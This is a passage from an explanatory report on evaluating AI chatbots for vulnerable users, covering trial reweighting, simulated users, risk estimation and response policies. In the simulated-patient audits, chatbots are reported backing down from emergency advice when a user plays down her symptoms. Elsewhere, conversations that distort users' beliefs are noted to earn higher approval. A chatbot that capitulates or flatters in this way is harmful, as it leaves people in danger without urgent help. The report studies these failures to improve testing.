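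Exclusion rules often break this second assumption. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) explains that if the traits that kept people out of a trial also affect how well the treatment works, the trial's results extend only to people who could have joined. Reweighting the Therabot trial's participants could not provide evidence about people in treatment for active suicidality, because the researchers did not admit any.

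### Small and missing groups

A pilot can include a group but have too few of its members to estimate their error rate precisely. If the pilot in the example had 200 participants, only 10 would have complex needs. Two errors among those 10 people give the expected rate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. Reweighting increases the effect of this imprecision on the overall estimate, because it counts each participant with complex needs nearly ten times as much as one with simple needs. Even if the developer knew the 4% rate for simple needs exactly, the interval for the reweighted error rate would run from 3.5% to 21%.

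If the pilot excluded people with complex needs, the AI's error rate for them could be anything from 0% to 100%. The error rate among real users would then be between ⅔ × 4% = 2.7% and ⅔ × 4% + ⅓ × 100% = 36%. Enrolling more people with simple needs would not narrow this range, because its width depends only on the share of real users who were excluded.

Outside knowledge can narrow the range. People with complex needs are unlikely to have a lower error rate than people with simple needs, which raises the minimum to 4%. If the developer also assumes that the tool doesn't raise the error rate of people with complex needs above the 50% they would have without it, the maximum falls to 19%. But the developer is often trying to find out whether the tool makes these people worse off.

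### How well reweighting has worked

The Opower trials are an unusually good test of reweighting because the results at the later sites are known. Allcott reweighted households at the first ten sites so that their average characteristics matched those of households at the next 101. He used only characteristics associated with savings at the early sites, and kept the weights as equal as possible.

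Reweighting the data lowered the predicted savings from 1.7% to about 1.67%, but the later sites achieved 1.26%, so reweighting corrected almost none of the error. In a national program, the error would have overstated the first year's savings by about $560 million.

The first assumption seems to have failed. Allcott doubts that even all 111 trials would be enough for an unbiased national prediction, because the sites also differed in ways he could not measure. Predictions from randomised trials at other sites were still more accurate than same-site estimates that compared electricity use before and after the letters began.

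Psychology experiments give similar results. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) used two projects in which laboratories around the world repeated the same experiments, giving 680 studies at 65 sites. They predicted each site's result from another site's data, adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political views. The adjusted estimates were not reliably closer to the real results than unadjusted ones. The 95% prediction intervals contained the real result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than intervals calculated without adjustment. The paper also cites research on welfare-to-work experiments in which differences between participants explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

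When Jin and colleagues put measured and unmeasured differences between two sites on a common scale, the unmeasured differences were usually no larger than the measured ones. A developer could therefore treat a large measured difference between the pilot and the target population as a warning, and widen the range of predictions accordingly. They caution that this applies where sites differ by accident, as when laboratories try to copy each other and fall slightly short. It may not hold where the method of recruitment changes, as it does when a pilot deliberately screens out high-risk patients.

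In medicine, reweighting has moved estimates in both directions. *Linking clinical trial data with real-world data for enhanced clinical evidence generation* describes trials of a heart valve replacement in which researchers reweighted participants to resemble Medicare patients, who were frailer. The estimated reduction in death or stroke grew from 8.4% to 11.4%. In another heart study, the benefit of longer treatment with anti-clotting drugs shrank and lost statistical significance after reweighting. These examples don't show whether the corrected figures are right.

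Webster-Clark, Lund and colleagues (2020), in *Reweighting Oranges to Apples*, compared a reweighted trial with records from ordinary care. The trial tested dabigatran and warfarin, two drugs that prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The results for stroke were similar. For patients like those who were starting dabigatran, the estimated two-year risk of death was lower with dabigatran than with warfarin by 0.57 percentage points in the reweighted trial and 1.9 points in the records. The estimated risk of stomach and bowel bleeding was higher with dabigatran by 1.8 points in the trial and 0.14 points in the records. But in ordinary care, doctors choose who gets which drug. If they gave dabigatran to healthier patients, the records would make it look too safe on both counts, so the trial may have been more accurate.

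### Recruiting more of the people who matter

It is safer to recruit enough people from each important group in the first place. Oversampling means enrolling a larger proportion of people from a group than its share of the population, then weighting the results to restore the right proportions. For a medical or legal chatbot, the obvious group to oversample is people without a human alternative. A developer might find them on clinic waiting lists or among people legal aid offices have turned away.

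Suppose the developer in the example still has 200 participants but enrols 100 with complex needs and 100 with simple needs. Twenty errors among the 100 with complex needs would give a 95% interval for their error rate of about 13% to 29%, instead of 3% to 56%. The raw error rate for the whole sample would be 12%, which is too high for the real users, but reweighting brings it back to 9.3%, with a margin of error of just under 4 percentage points. An even split is slightly more precise here than a sample that matches the real users, because results vary more among people with complex needs.

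Researchers can use this design to measure how well the system works for a group that a normal pilot would barely include, and to predict the average result if that group's share of users changes. But the recruits may still be unrepresentative of their group. For example, people on a waiting list who agree to take part in research may be better organised than those who don't.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers name their subgroups before the trial begins, including groups with different levels of AI literacy, and calculate how many people they need to detect differences between them. It also proposes a standard wording for results that states the population, the size of the effect and what people used instead of AI. The framework is new, and nobody has yet tested whether following it produces better studies.

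Very small pilots may be an exception to the case for a mixed sample. In *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026) modelled a pilot used only to decide, by a test of statistical significance, whether to run a larger trial. The best sample resembles the target population when the budget is large, but comes from a single group when the budget is very small, because spreading a few participants over several groups can make a real effect hard to detect. Which group is best depends on how large an effect the researchers expect there, how well that effect predicts the effect in the target population, and how much recruitment costs.

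In the worked example, a randomised trial would need about 80 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the tool's benefit if it enrolled only people with complex needs, and about 490 if it enrolled the same mix as the real users. The smaller trial would be a sensible first step, but it would miss the harm to people with simple needs. If a large, representative trial will follow, it can catch such problems, so researchers can start with the group where they expect the largest effect, even if it is less typical of the target population. When one trial alone decides whether to adopt a treatment, Li and colleagues find that a single group is still the best choice under a very tight budget, but researchers should then put more weight on how well that group predicts the effect in the target population.

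### The effect on whom?

Even with the right participants, a pilot can answer different questions. A school deciding whether to buy an AI tutor needs to know the average effect of offering it, including on students who ignore it. A student deciding whether to keep using the tutor cares about its effect on students who use it. A charity considering advertising a legal chatbot needs to know how much the chatbot would help the people the advertising would bring in, who may be quite unlike existing users.

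*Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Heckman and Vytlacil, 2005) connects these questions through the marginal treatment effect. In its model, people take up a treatment when they expect to gain more from it than they give up, for reasons researchers can only partly observe. Each person has a reluctance rank, u, from 0 for the keenest to 1 for the most reluctant. If take-up is 30%, the users are the people with u below 0.3. The marginal treatment effect at u is the average benefit for people at that rank, who would be undecided if take-up were exactly u.

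Suppose an AI system reduces wrong decisions by 12 − 20u percentage points, so the keenest people gain 12 points and the benefit falls steadily as reluctance rises. With take-up at 30%, the same system has all of the following effects.

| Effect | People it averages over | Reduction in wrong decisions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the offer | Everyone offered the system | 2.7 |
| Effect on users | The 30% who use it | 9 |
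| Effect at the margin | People only just willing to use it | 6 |
| Effect of doubling take-up | The next 30% | 3 |
| Effect of universal use | Everyone, if all used it | 2 |

A developer that expected its next group of users to gain the same 9 points as its current users would overestimate their benefit threefold. The most reluctant 40% would lose 4 points on average. Selection is advantageous in this example because the people most willing to use the AI get the largest net benefit. If the benefit instead rose with reluctance, as it might for struggling students who avoid a tutor that would help them, results from early users would understate the value of reaching everyone else.

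All the figures in the table except the effect of the offer would be the same if the benefit did not vary with reluctance. Heckman (2022), in *MTE as Generator*, notes that they would also be the same if the benefit varied but people did not act on it. Reweighting by age or insurance status cannot correct for this kind of selection, because reluctance varies among people who look identical in the data.

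### Randomising encouragement

A developer cannot withhold a chatbot that is already free to the public, but it can randomly choose who gets a reminder, a demonstration or a link. Comparing everyone who was encouraged in this way with everyone who was not gives the effect of the encouragement. Dividing that effect by the increase in the share of people who use the chatbot gives the chatbot's average effect on those who used it because they were encouraged.

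Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran a trial of this kind at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. When patients booked an appointment online, the hospital randomly chose half to receive a link to a medical chatbot and a message encouraging them to use it before their visit. The others got no access. The patients used the chatbot before 998 of 5,828 visits (17.1%). The chatbot usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines, but recommended diagnostic tests without caveats.

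Patients who were offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, compared with a usual rate of 87%. Dividing 4.6 by 0.171 gives a reduction of 27 points among the patients who used it. By the same calculation, a 2.7-point increase in diagnostic testing becomes 16 points among users. A hospital forecasting its drug spending needs the smaller figures, while the larger ones show how strongly the chatbot's advice affected the patients who sought it. Neither set shows whether patients were better off, since some of the prescriptions they didn't receive may have been useful.

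The 27-point effect also applies to a particular set of people. Younger patients, men, employed patients and first-time visitors were more likely to use the chatbot, at a hospital where 44% of patients were farmers. We cannot assume that older patients would respond the same way if persuaded to try it. The trial also excluded walk-in patients without an online appointment, who made up about a third of all visits. They are probably among the least likely to use a chatbot, and reweighting cannot account for them because the trial has no data on them.

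Dividing by take-up is valid only if the encouragement has no effect except through use of the system. That is plausible for a link that a patient never opened, but much less so for the Aspire tutoring trial, where the messages may also have led parents to pay more attention to schoolwork.

Sound trials can also give different results if they use different kinds of encouragement. A text message might persuade people who had forgotten about a chatbot, while help from a librarian might persuade people who had never used one. Heckman and Vytlacil point out that two researchers with the same data will measure different effects if they rely on different sources of variation in take-up. According to *Evaluating Marginal Policy Changes and the Average Effect of Treatment* (Carneiro, Heckman and Vytlacil, 2009), the effect of a small policy change likewise depends on the direction of the change.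 A developer should therefore test the encouragement it plans to use.

The calculation doesn't work if the same message attracts some people and repels others, as an invitation that stresses how advanced the AI is might do.

### Following up the people who don't use it

Information about non-users can show whether selection is adverse, even if the developer doesn't know who has complex needs. Suppose a developer offers the tool in the worked example to 1,000 randomly chosen people, leaves another 1,000 without it, and finds out what happened to all of them. In the first group, 300 people use the tool and 28 of them go wrong, while 62 of the 700 non-users go wrong. In the second group, 116 people go wrong.

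Because the groups were formed at random, the second should also contain about 700 people who would have ignored the tool, and about 62 of them should have made errors. The other 54 errors came from the 300 or so who would have used it. Without the tool, the people inclined to use it therefore have an error rate of 18%, compared with 9% for everyone else. With the tool, their error rate is 9.3%. The developer has learned that the tool attracts people with harder problems and roughly halves their errors. In groups of this size, chance could move the 18% by about 8 points either way, so a real trial would need to be larger.

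This works only if the developer can observe outcomes for people who never open the product. Hospital, school and court records often make that possible. The records in Sichuan covered every patient who attended, and the chatbot did not change how many attended. Chen and colleagues also surveyed patients about their satisfaction, but only 13% replied. About 11% of those offered the chatbot responded, compared with 13.5% of otherwise similar patients who were not offered it, so the survey results are much less reliable than the prescription figures.

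Where no such records exist, researchers can choose a random sample of dropouts and put most of their effort into reaching them. In the Medly trial, 285 of 929 students missed the final test. If Harrison and colleagues had picked 50 of the 285 at random and arranged for them to take the test at another time, each could have represented nearly six missing students. This would have tested directly whether the students who left had gained less than those who stayed. Some of the 50 would have refused, but if 40 had taken the test, the share of students not represented by any result would have fallen from 31% to about 6%.

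## How can developers test a system on the people who will use it?

Pilots can take months, while a developer may update its system every few weeks. Between pilots, the developer can estimate the risk to its users by finding out what share of them belong to each group, measuring the error rate for each group, and averaging those rates weighted by share. The people most at risk are the hardest to study, because they make up a small share of users and are difficult to recruit.

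### Finding out who the users are

Once a chatbot is public, its developer can learn about its users from their conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had language models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The study mainly measured how often a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, but it also measured how vulnerable the users seemed.

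The researchers used a four-level scale for vulnerability. "None" meant a stable person with good judgment and adequate support, and "mild" meant someone under some stress but coping well. "Moderate" covered acute distress, a major upheaval or impaired decision-making, and "severe" covered acute crisis or immediate danger. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have more than 300,000 such conversations daily.

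Sharma and colleagues also found that most vulnerable people had some other support, but with gaps, such as a therapist from whom they hid their symptoms. People with strong support outnumbered those with none. This fits the survey evidence that distressed people often use AI alongside other help, but researchers can see this help in the transcripts only when users mention it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for ChatGPT both by user and by message.

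| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures are not strictly comparable, because the message figure also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. Sharma and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. If that estimate is right, about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

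People in crisis may still send many messages, even though signs of crisis are rarer among messages than among users. Someone with signs of psychosis may also ask ChatGPT about recipes or work. If these users send as many messages as the average user, about one in seven of their messages shows such signs. If they send three times as many, about one in 21 does. OpenAI's figures fit either case, so they don't show what share of all use comes from people in crisis.

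Developers can also use information that people give when they sign up. OpenAI has published the share of messages on each topic sent by each age group in September 2026, although only for users who reported their age. It also compares users with typically masculine and feminine first names. Neither age nor first name shows whether someone can get a doctor or a lawyer. A developer could ask a random sample of users whether they can, but people in a crisis might not stop to answer.

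### Classifier errors and privacy

When a group is rare, a small classifier error can badly distort the estimate of its size. Suppose that one conversation in 300 involves severe vulnerability, and that a classifier detects 90% of these but wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It will flag 0.8% of all conversations, and only 38% of those will be real cases. A developer that knows both error rates can correct the total:

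true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

In this example, the formula gives the right answer of 0.33%. But a developer that believed the false alarm rate was 0.3% would estimate a share of 0.56%, and one that believed it was 0.7% would estimate 0.11%. An uncertainty of 0.2 percentage points either way produces estimates that differ fivefold. OpenAI acknowledges this problem, noting that it has to accept some false alarms to detect enough real cases.

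Sharma and colleagues' classifier came within one level of people's ratings more than 95% of the time. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of "moderate" counts as agreeing with one of "severe". The first model also missed about 10% of the conversations it should have passed to the second. Their figure of one in 300 is good evidence that severe vulnerability is uncommon but not negligible, and much weaker evidence of the exact rate.

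Classifiers may also make more mistakes with some groups than others. A crisis is easier to recognise when someone describes it plainly than when they play it down or write in a second language. A developer can check for this by having people label a random sample of conversations in each language, including some that the classifier did not flag.

Such checks can conflict with privacy. Sharma and colleagues used a tool called Clio, which shows researchers totals and summaries of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves. This protects users but makes mistakes harder to find, and the summaries did not always match the conversations. A developer that only wants to know the size of each group can at least avoid attaching a lasting label such as "vulnerable" to anyone's account, where it could leak or influence what the company tries to sell them.

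### Recruiting people from each group

Developers can measure a group's error rate most directly by recruiting its members and giving them the same tasks as everyone else. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) did this with an AI customer service agent, built on GPT-4o, that could look up and change orders. Participants played customers with written instructions, for example to return a product. Each completed four of 18 tasks in a total of 35 to 40 minutes.

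The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with White Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 or over (52.1% compared with 33.4%), but that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

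Dialect may not fully explain the difference, because the two groups could have differed in other ways the researchers did not measure. The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0% of tasks compared with 25.2%), which suggests misunderstanding. Some of this may have come from participants misreading their instructions, whereas real customers have no instructions and already know what they want to return. When Seshadri and colleagues reviewed 45 failed conversations with participants from all the groups, they attributed 62% of the failures to the participant alone.

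GPT-4o is old, so the gap may be a different size with current agents. The design is still useful and cheap enough to repeat, but it needs more people than one might expect. Most groups, defined by age and dialect or country, had about 40 people, who together completed about 160 tasks. A developer comparing two groups of that size would have a good chance of detecting only gaps of at least 16 percentage points.

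### Simulated users

Many developers replace human participants with simulated users, which are language models that play the role of people in test conversations. Simulated users are cheap enough to use before every update, but they may represent some groups better than others.

Seshadri and colleagues chose their 18 tasks so that the agent succeeded with simulated users exactly half the time on average. That average almost matched the agent's success with real speakers of Standard American English, but it was about 11 percentage points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. When they compared simulated and real success at each level of difficulty, the average gap was 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English speakers. Chance explains part of both gaps, because an agent that fails a task five times out of five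 in simulation has probably been unlucky and will do better next time. But this applies to both groups, so it does not explain why the gap is larger for one than the other.

A simulation can also roughly match a group's average success rate and still mispredict which tasks its members will find difficult. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded almost as often with Indians (46.2%) as with speakers of Standard American English (49.2%). Yet the average gap between simulated and real success was 18.9 points for Indians and 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English.

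Simulated users are generally easier to serve than real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 customer service tasks in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave complete information at the start and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, where a person might have complained. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Simulated users also rated the agents too favourably. As a simulated user, GPT-5.1, for instance, gave overall ratings that were too high by 18% of the scale.

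Good simulators may still be adequate for roughly estimating average success. When Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rate with the best-calibrated simulators differed from its rate with people by about 10 points on average. The difference was 22 points for the least accurate simulator and about 8 points between separate groups of people.

Simulated users are also more forthcoming than real ones. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared them with the users in 1,000 real chatbot conversations on topics that included physical and mental health. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while general-purpose models playing users wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also disclosed more about their relationships and plans, and most made fewer language errors. A simulated patient would therefore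 probably supply many of the details that Bean and colleagues' participants left out, making the chatbot look better than it is.

A more varied set of simulated users might help. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can fail. It can do things that real people rarely do, or never do things that they often do. The second failure is more worrying for adverse selection, because if no simulated user types a vague three-word question, the test will leave out the people who do. All 24 simulators tested behaved very differently from real users, and larger models were not reliably better. Most simulators resembled one another, so using several may add little variety, but combining two with complementary behaviour came closer to matching real users. The conversations were about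 coding and writing, and it is uncertain whether the same combinations would work for medical or legal questions.

Developers should also use the same simulator when they compare versions of a system. In a separate test by Seshadri and colleagues, an unchanged agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when they replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user.

Existing checks on simulated users miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as forgetting their requirements or accepting broken work. Four existing sets of checks each caught at most six. A new set caught all ten, although its designers knew which faults they were looking for. It tests whether simulated users rank agents correctly, behave like real users as a group, and keep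 the goals, constraints and manner of the individual they represent. The last test is especially relevant to people with few alternatives, because a simulated patient who forgets that she has no transport will accept advice that the real patient could not follow.

### Simulated patients based on real conversations

Simulated users are more useful for finding faults than for measuring how often they occur. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes an audit that compared simulated users with various mental health problems to a simulated healthy adult who made the same kinds of request. The audit found more worrying chatbot behaviour towards the vulnerable users. Those with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally drew less worrying behaviour, except when they sought to depend on the chatbot or planned something risky. A developer that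 tested each group with only one kind of request could miss such exceptions.

*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) based its simulated users on the people who use three health chatbots on WhatsApp. One chatbot advises teachers and parents in South Africa about children's hearing, another coaches women in Kenya on diabetes and lifestyle, and the third checks whether patients in India can safely join a breathing rehabilitation programme. Local staff studied samples of real conversations and corrected the simulated users until they seemed realistic. One simulated user was a Kenyan woman who had been told to eat brown rice and oats but could afford only cheap flour and maize. Mittal and colleagues had to specify behaviour such as resisting advice, because simulated users are otherwise too cooperative.

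In more than 5,000 conversation turns, the chatbots often recognised an emergency but withdrew their advice when the user played it down. For example, one simulated user was 32 weeks pregnant and had noticed her baby moving less. When she suggested that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot agreed that this could be normal. The Kenyan chatbot initially stuck to its emergency advice in only 2 of 9 such scenarios, but did so in all 9 after changes to its instructions and software. Developers would miss this fault if they tested only the chatbot's first answer. It would probably do the most harm to people who can't afford treatment or a day off work, because they have more reason to play down their symptoms.

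Some faults came from the software around the model. The Kenyan system could end a conversation when the user said "thanks", even during an unresolved emergency. In another case, it referred a user to a clinician and returned her to the main menu, so nobody saw her next message, in which she described voices telling her to harm her baby. In India, a medically trained model handled English well but missed important phrases in Hindi, such as "only for a week". By the second round of testing, the number of simulated patients wrongly cleared for the programme had fallen from four to none.

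These tests cannot show how often real users would meet the same faults. Mittal and colleagues chose the scenarios and made the simulated users push back, but they don't know how often real patients push back. Even if a chatbot passed nine out of nine randomly chosen scenarios, its true failure rate could be as high as a third. Scores improved between rounds, but they are not directly comparable because Mittal and colleagues also added scenarios. In Kenya and South Africa, a single clinician decided what the right response was, and in one case the evaluation team disagreed with the Kenyan programme's clinical lead about how serious a mistake was.

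After the changes, the South African chatbot stopped reassuring the parent of a child with possible meningitis, but it never recommended anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy soon. Mittal and colleagues conclude that developers still need to monitor real conversations and should repeat the tests whenever the underlying model changes.

### Adding up the risk

A developer that knows how much each group uses the system, how often it fails them and how serious the failures are can estimate the total risk:

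risk = sum over groups of (share of use × error rate × severity).

The result depends on whether "share of use" means a share of users or of messages. In the earlier example, people with complex needs made up a third of users, and the system's error rate was 20% for them and 4% for people with simple needs. Suppose these error rates apply to each message, and each person with complex needs sends three times as many messages as a person with simple needs. People with complex needs then account for 60% of messages. The average error rate is still 9.3% per user, but it is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 4% = 13.6% per message.

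The share of users who ever get a wrong answer differs from both figures. If people with simple needs send 5 messages a week and people with complex needs send 15, and errors occur independently, then 18% of the first group and 96% of the second will get at least one wrong answer in a week, which comes to 44% of all users. The real share would probably be lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult conversations. Developers need this share to estimate how many people they might harm, and the rate per message to decide how many reviewers to hire.

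Measuring severity requires judging how much worse one error is than another. Experts can do this, or a model can judge answers against user profiles, as in Kempermann and colleagues' study. If an error is five times as harmful for someone with complex needs as for other users, people with complex needs bear 97% of the total harm from wrong messages. If all errors are equally harmful, they still bear 88%. The choice of weights greatly changes the total harm, but in both cases the developer should worry most about people with complex needs.

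The error rates should come from ordinary conversations. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and an automated grader rated 91% of the new version's replies as meeting the company's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. These figures are useful for comparing versions, but OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad replies, so putting the remaining 9% into the formula would probably overstate the risk. The rate also depends on who grades the replies, since the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

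The formula measures only the harm from errors. To measure net benefit, a developer has to compare that total with the harm the same people would suffer without the tool. In the worked example, if each person has one outcome and errors among people with complex needs count five times as much as other errors, the total harm per 100 users is 36 with the tool and 85 without it.

### Averages and worst groups

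Developers can miss poor service to a small group if they look only at the average success rate. If speakers of African American Vernacular English made up 10% of the customer service agent's users and speakers of Standard American English made up the rest, the average would be 49.5%. That is only about one point below the rate for speakers of Standard American English, although the agent does 11 points worse for the smaller group.

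A worst-group score avoids this by reporting only the result for the group with the highest error rate. It can lead to a different decision. Suppose a developer revises the tool in the worked example so that it makes fewer mistakes with simple needs but slightly more with complex ones.

| Error rate | Current version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Simple needs | 4% | 1% |
| Complex needs | 20% | 22% |
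| Average per user | 9.3% | 8.0% |
| Average per message | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Worst group | 20% | 22% |

The revised version is better for the average user, the same for the average message, and worse for the worst-served group. The worst-group score also has the advantage of not depending on group sizes, which are often uncertain.

The error rate of the worst group can be misleading when there are many small groups. If ten groups all had a true error rate of 10%, and the developer tested 50 conversations from each, the worst group would appear to have an error rate of about 17% by chance alone. The developer should test that group again on new conversations before concluding that it has a problem.

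The score can also give a developer a reason to turn away people with complex needs, even though the tool helps them. In the worked example, people with simple needs fare worst by net benefit, because theirs is the only group whose error rate the tool raises. A developer should therefore report both averages and group results and, where possible, compare each group's results with those of its human alternative.

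### Repeating the estimate after release

The mix of users can change without any change to the model. A voice feature might attract people who struggle to type, and a clinic's closure might leave its patients with no other source of help. If people with complex needs grew from a third to half of users in the worked example, and still sent three times as many messages as others, the error rate per message would rise from 13.6% to 16%. The rate can also fall if people with simple needs lose their professionals, as in the earlier example of funding cuts.

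Sharma and colleagues found signs of such a change in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Signs of moderate or severe vulnerability became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. More vulnerable people may have started using Claude or rating their conversations, or users may have become more willing to talk about their problems. Improvements in the model could also have contributed. If it made fewer basic errors, users would have left fewer ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated.

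A changing mix of users can hide an improvement in the system. Suppose an update cuts both groups' error rates by 15%, to 3.4% for simple needs and 17% for complex needs, while people with complex needs grow from a third to half of users. The error rate per user rises from 9.3% to 10.2%, although the tool is more accurate for both groups. With the old mix, it would have fallen to 7.9%, so the update reduced the error rate by 1.4 percentage points and the change in users added 2.3.

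Users' approval is a poor substitute for this testing. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Similarly, a patient who wants to hear that her symptoms are harmless may be pleased with a chatbot that says so.

To compare one year with another, a developer has to apply the same classifier to both, because a change in the definition of vulnerability can look like a change in the users. This is difficult if the developer deletes old conversations to protect privacy. Sharma and colleagues studied rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. A developer could instead run both the old and new classifiers on current conversations whenever it changes the definition, and keep only the totals.

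## How should an assistant respond when it cannot see who is asking?

A developer can estimate how many of its users have no doctor or lawyer, but the assistant usually can't tell whether the sender of a particular message is one of them. It will give much the same reply to everyone who sends that message, so each reply is in effect a response policy, a rule for answering a given message. We can judge that policy by its effects on everyone who might send the message.

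### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices" because people with "different intentions and needs" send Claude messages. In one exercise, Claude should imagine 1,000 users asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most would be curious or worried about an accident, a few might mean harm, and the information is easy to find anyway, so Claude should say which chemicals to keep apart.

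Whether an assistant should answer depends on the size of the possible harm and benefit as well as the share of senders who are dangerous. Anthropic wants Claude to decline some requests even if only one user in a million could use the answer to harm people, and to fulfil other requests even if most senders mean ill, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. If one sender in 1,000 would do harm of size H, and each of the other 999 would gain b, answering does more harm than good when H is greater than 999b.

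These examples concern bad intentions, but the same reasoning applies when people differ in what they need. Anthropic also asks for more care in consumer products, which vulnerable people are more likely to use. It says that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe, since it may fail people seeking important resources.

The nearest guidance from OpenAI (2025) is on missing information, in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec. Under this guidance, the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. Usually it should attempt an answer and state its assumptions. If asked about colleges in Rochester, for instance, it should list those in New York and mention that there are other Rochesters. If it can't read the label in a photo of a pill bottle, it should ask for the name of the medicine. If someone it has no information about asks how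 to use a chainsaw, it should assume they are a beginner.

OpenAI's guidance starts from a single conversation, while Anthropic's starts from all the people who might send the same message, but they often lead to the same reply. The expected harm from making an assumption about the user depends on how often that assumption is wrong, which depends on who sends the message.

OpenAI has since revised its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) organises the guidance around five values and stresses good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. One value is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). A new subsection explains how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's view of what someone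 wants. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

### The people who ask are not the public

Suppose that 10% of people have no clinician, and that they ask chatbots about their health three times as often as everyone else. For every 90 questions from the 90% who have a clinician, there are 30 from the 10% who don't, so people without a clinician are 25% of askers. "See your doctor" then fails one asker in four, although it would suit nine members of the public in ten. In general, if a share s of the public has no clinician and asks r times as often as the rest, then

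share of askers without a clinician = rs / (rs + 1 − s).

The threefold difference is only an illustration. In the KFF poll, uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to ask AI about mental health but no more likely to ask about physical health. If 10% of adults were uninsured, they would make up about 19% of the people asking about mental health and 10% of those asking about physical health. The share also depends on the specific message. Most people who ask how to make a month's insulin last six weeks will be struggling to get more.

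A developer who assumes the wrong mix of users can choose the wrong reply. The table gives invented rates of bad outcomes, such as a serious illness going untreated, for three ways of answering the same message.

| Reply | People with a clinician | People without one | Bad outcomes per 1,000 members of the public | Bad outcomes per 1,000 askers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "See your doctor" | 2% | 20% | 38 | 65 |
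| Advice that works without a doctor | 4% | 10% | 46 | 55 |
| Ask about access, then give the better of the two | 2% | 10% | 28 | 40 |

A developer that could give only one of the first two replies would choose "see your doctor" if it judged them by their effects on a representative sample of the public. But among the people who actually ask, that reply leads to more bad outcomes than the other. The two replies are equally good when one asker in six has no clinician.

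### Asking a question first

Asking does best in the table because each person gets the reply that suits them. It can also bring out details about symptoms that people leave out, such as how suddenly a headache began, which one of Bean and colleagues' participants failed to mention.

But some people will leave without answering. Suppose that those who leave get no advice, and that 3% of those with a clinician and 25% of those without one then have a bad outcome. In that case, asking first is better than giving everyone self-contained advice only if fewer than a third of people leave. The people most likely to leave may be those who find typing hard or are too ill to continue. An assistant can avoid most of this harm by giving useful advice immediately and putting its question at the end. OpenAI recommends advising and asking in the same response where feasible. In an apparent emergency, the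 advice to get help should come before any question.

There is little direct evidence on how well asking users questions works. The newer models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested often asked questions, but there was no patient to answer them. A trial could randomly assign real users to an assistant that asks questions or one that doesn't, then compare what the users do next.

OpenAI says the assistant should never ask about someone's intentions to decide whether to refuse. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb without suggesting that they want to build one, the model should calculate it and not ask about their plans. Asking whether a user has access to a doctor serves a different purpose, because the answer determines which help would be useful.

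People could still lie about their access to try to get a fuller answer. Anthropic accepts that Claude usually can't check such claims, but lets them affect the reply, partly because a person who lies takes on some responsibility for what follows. That seems reasonable when the only person at risk is the one asking.

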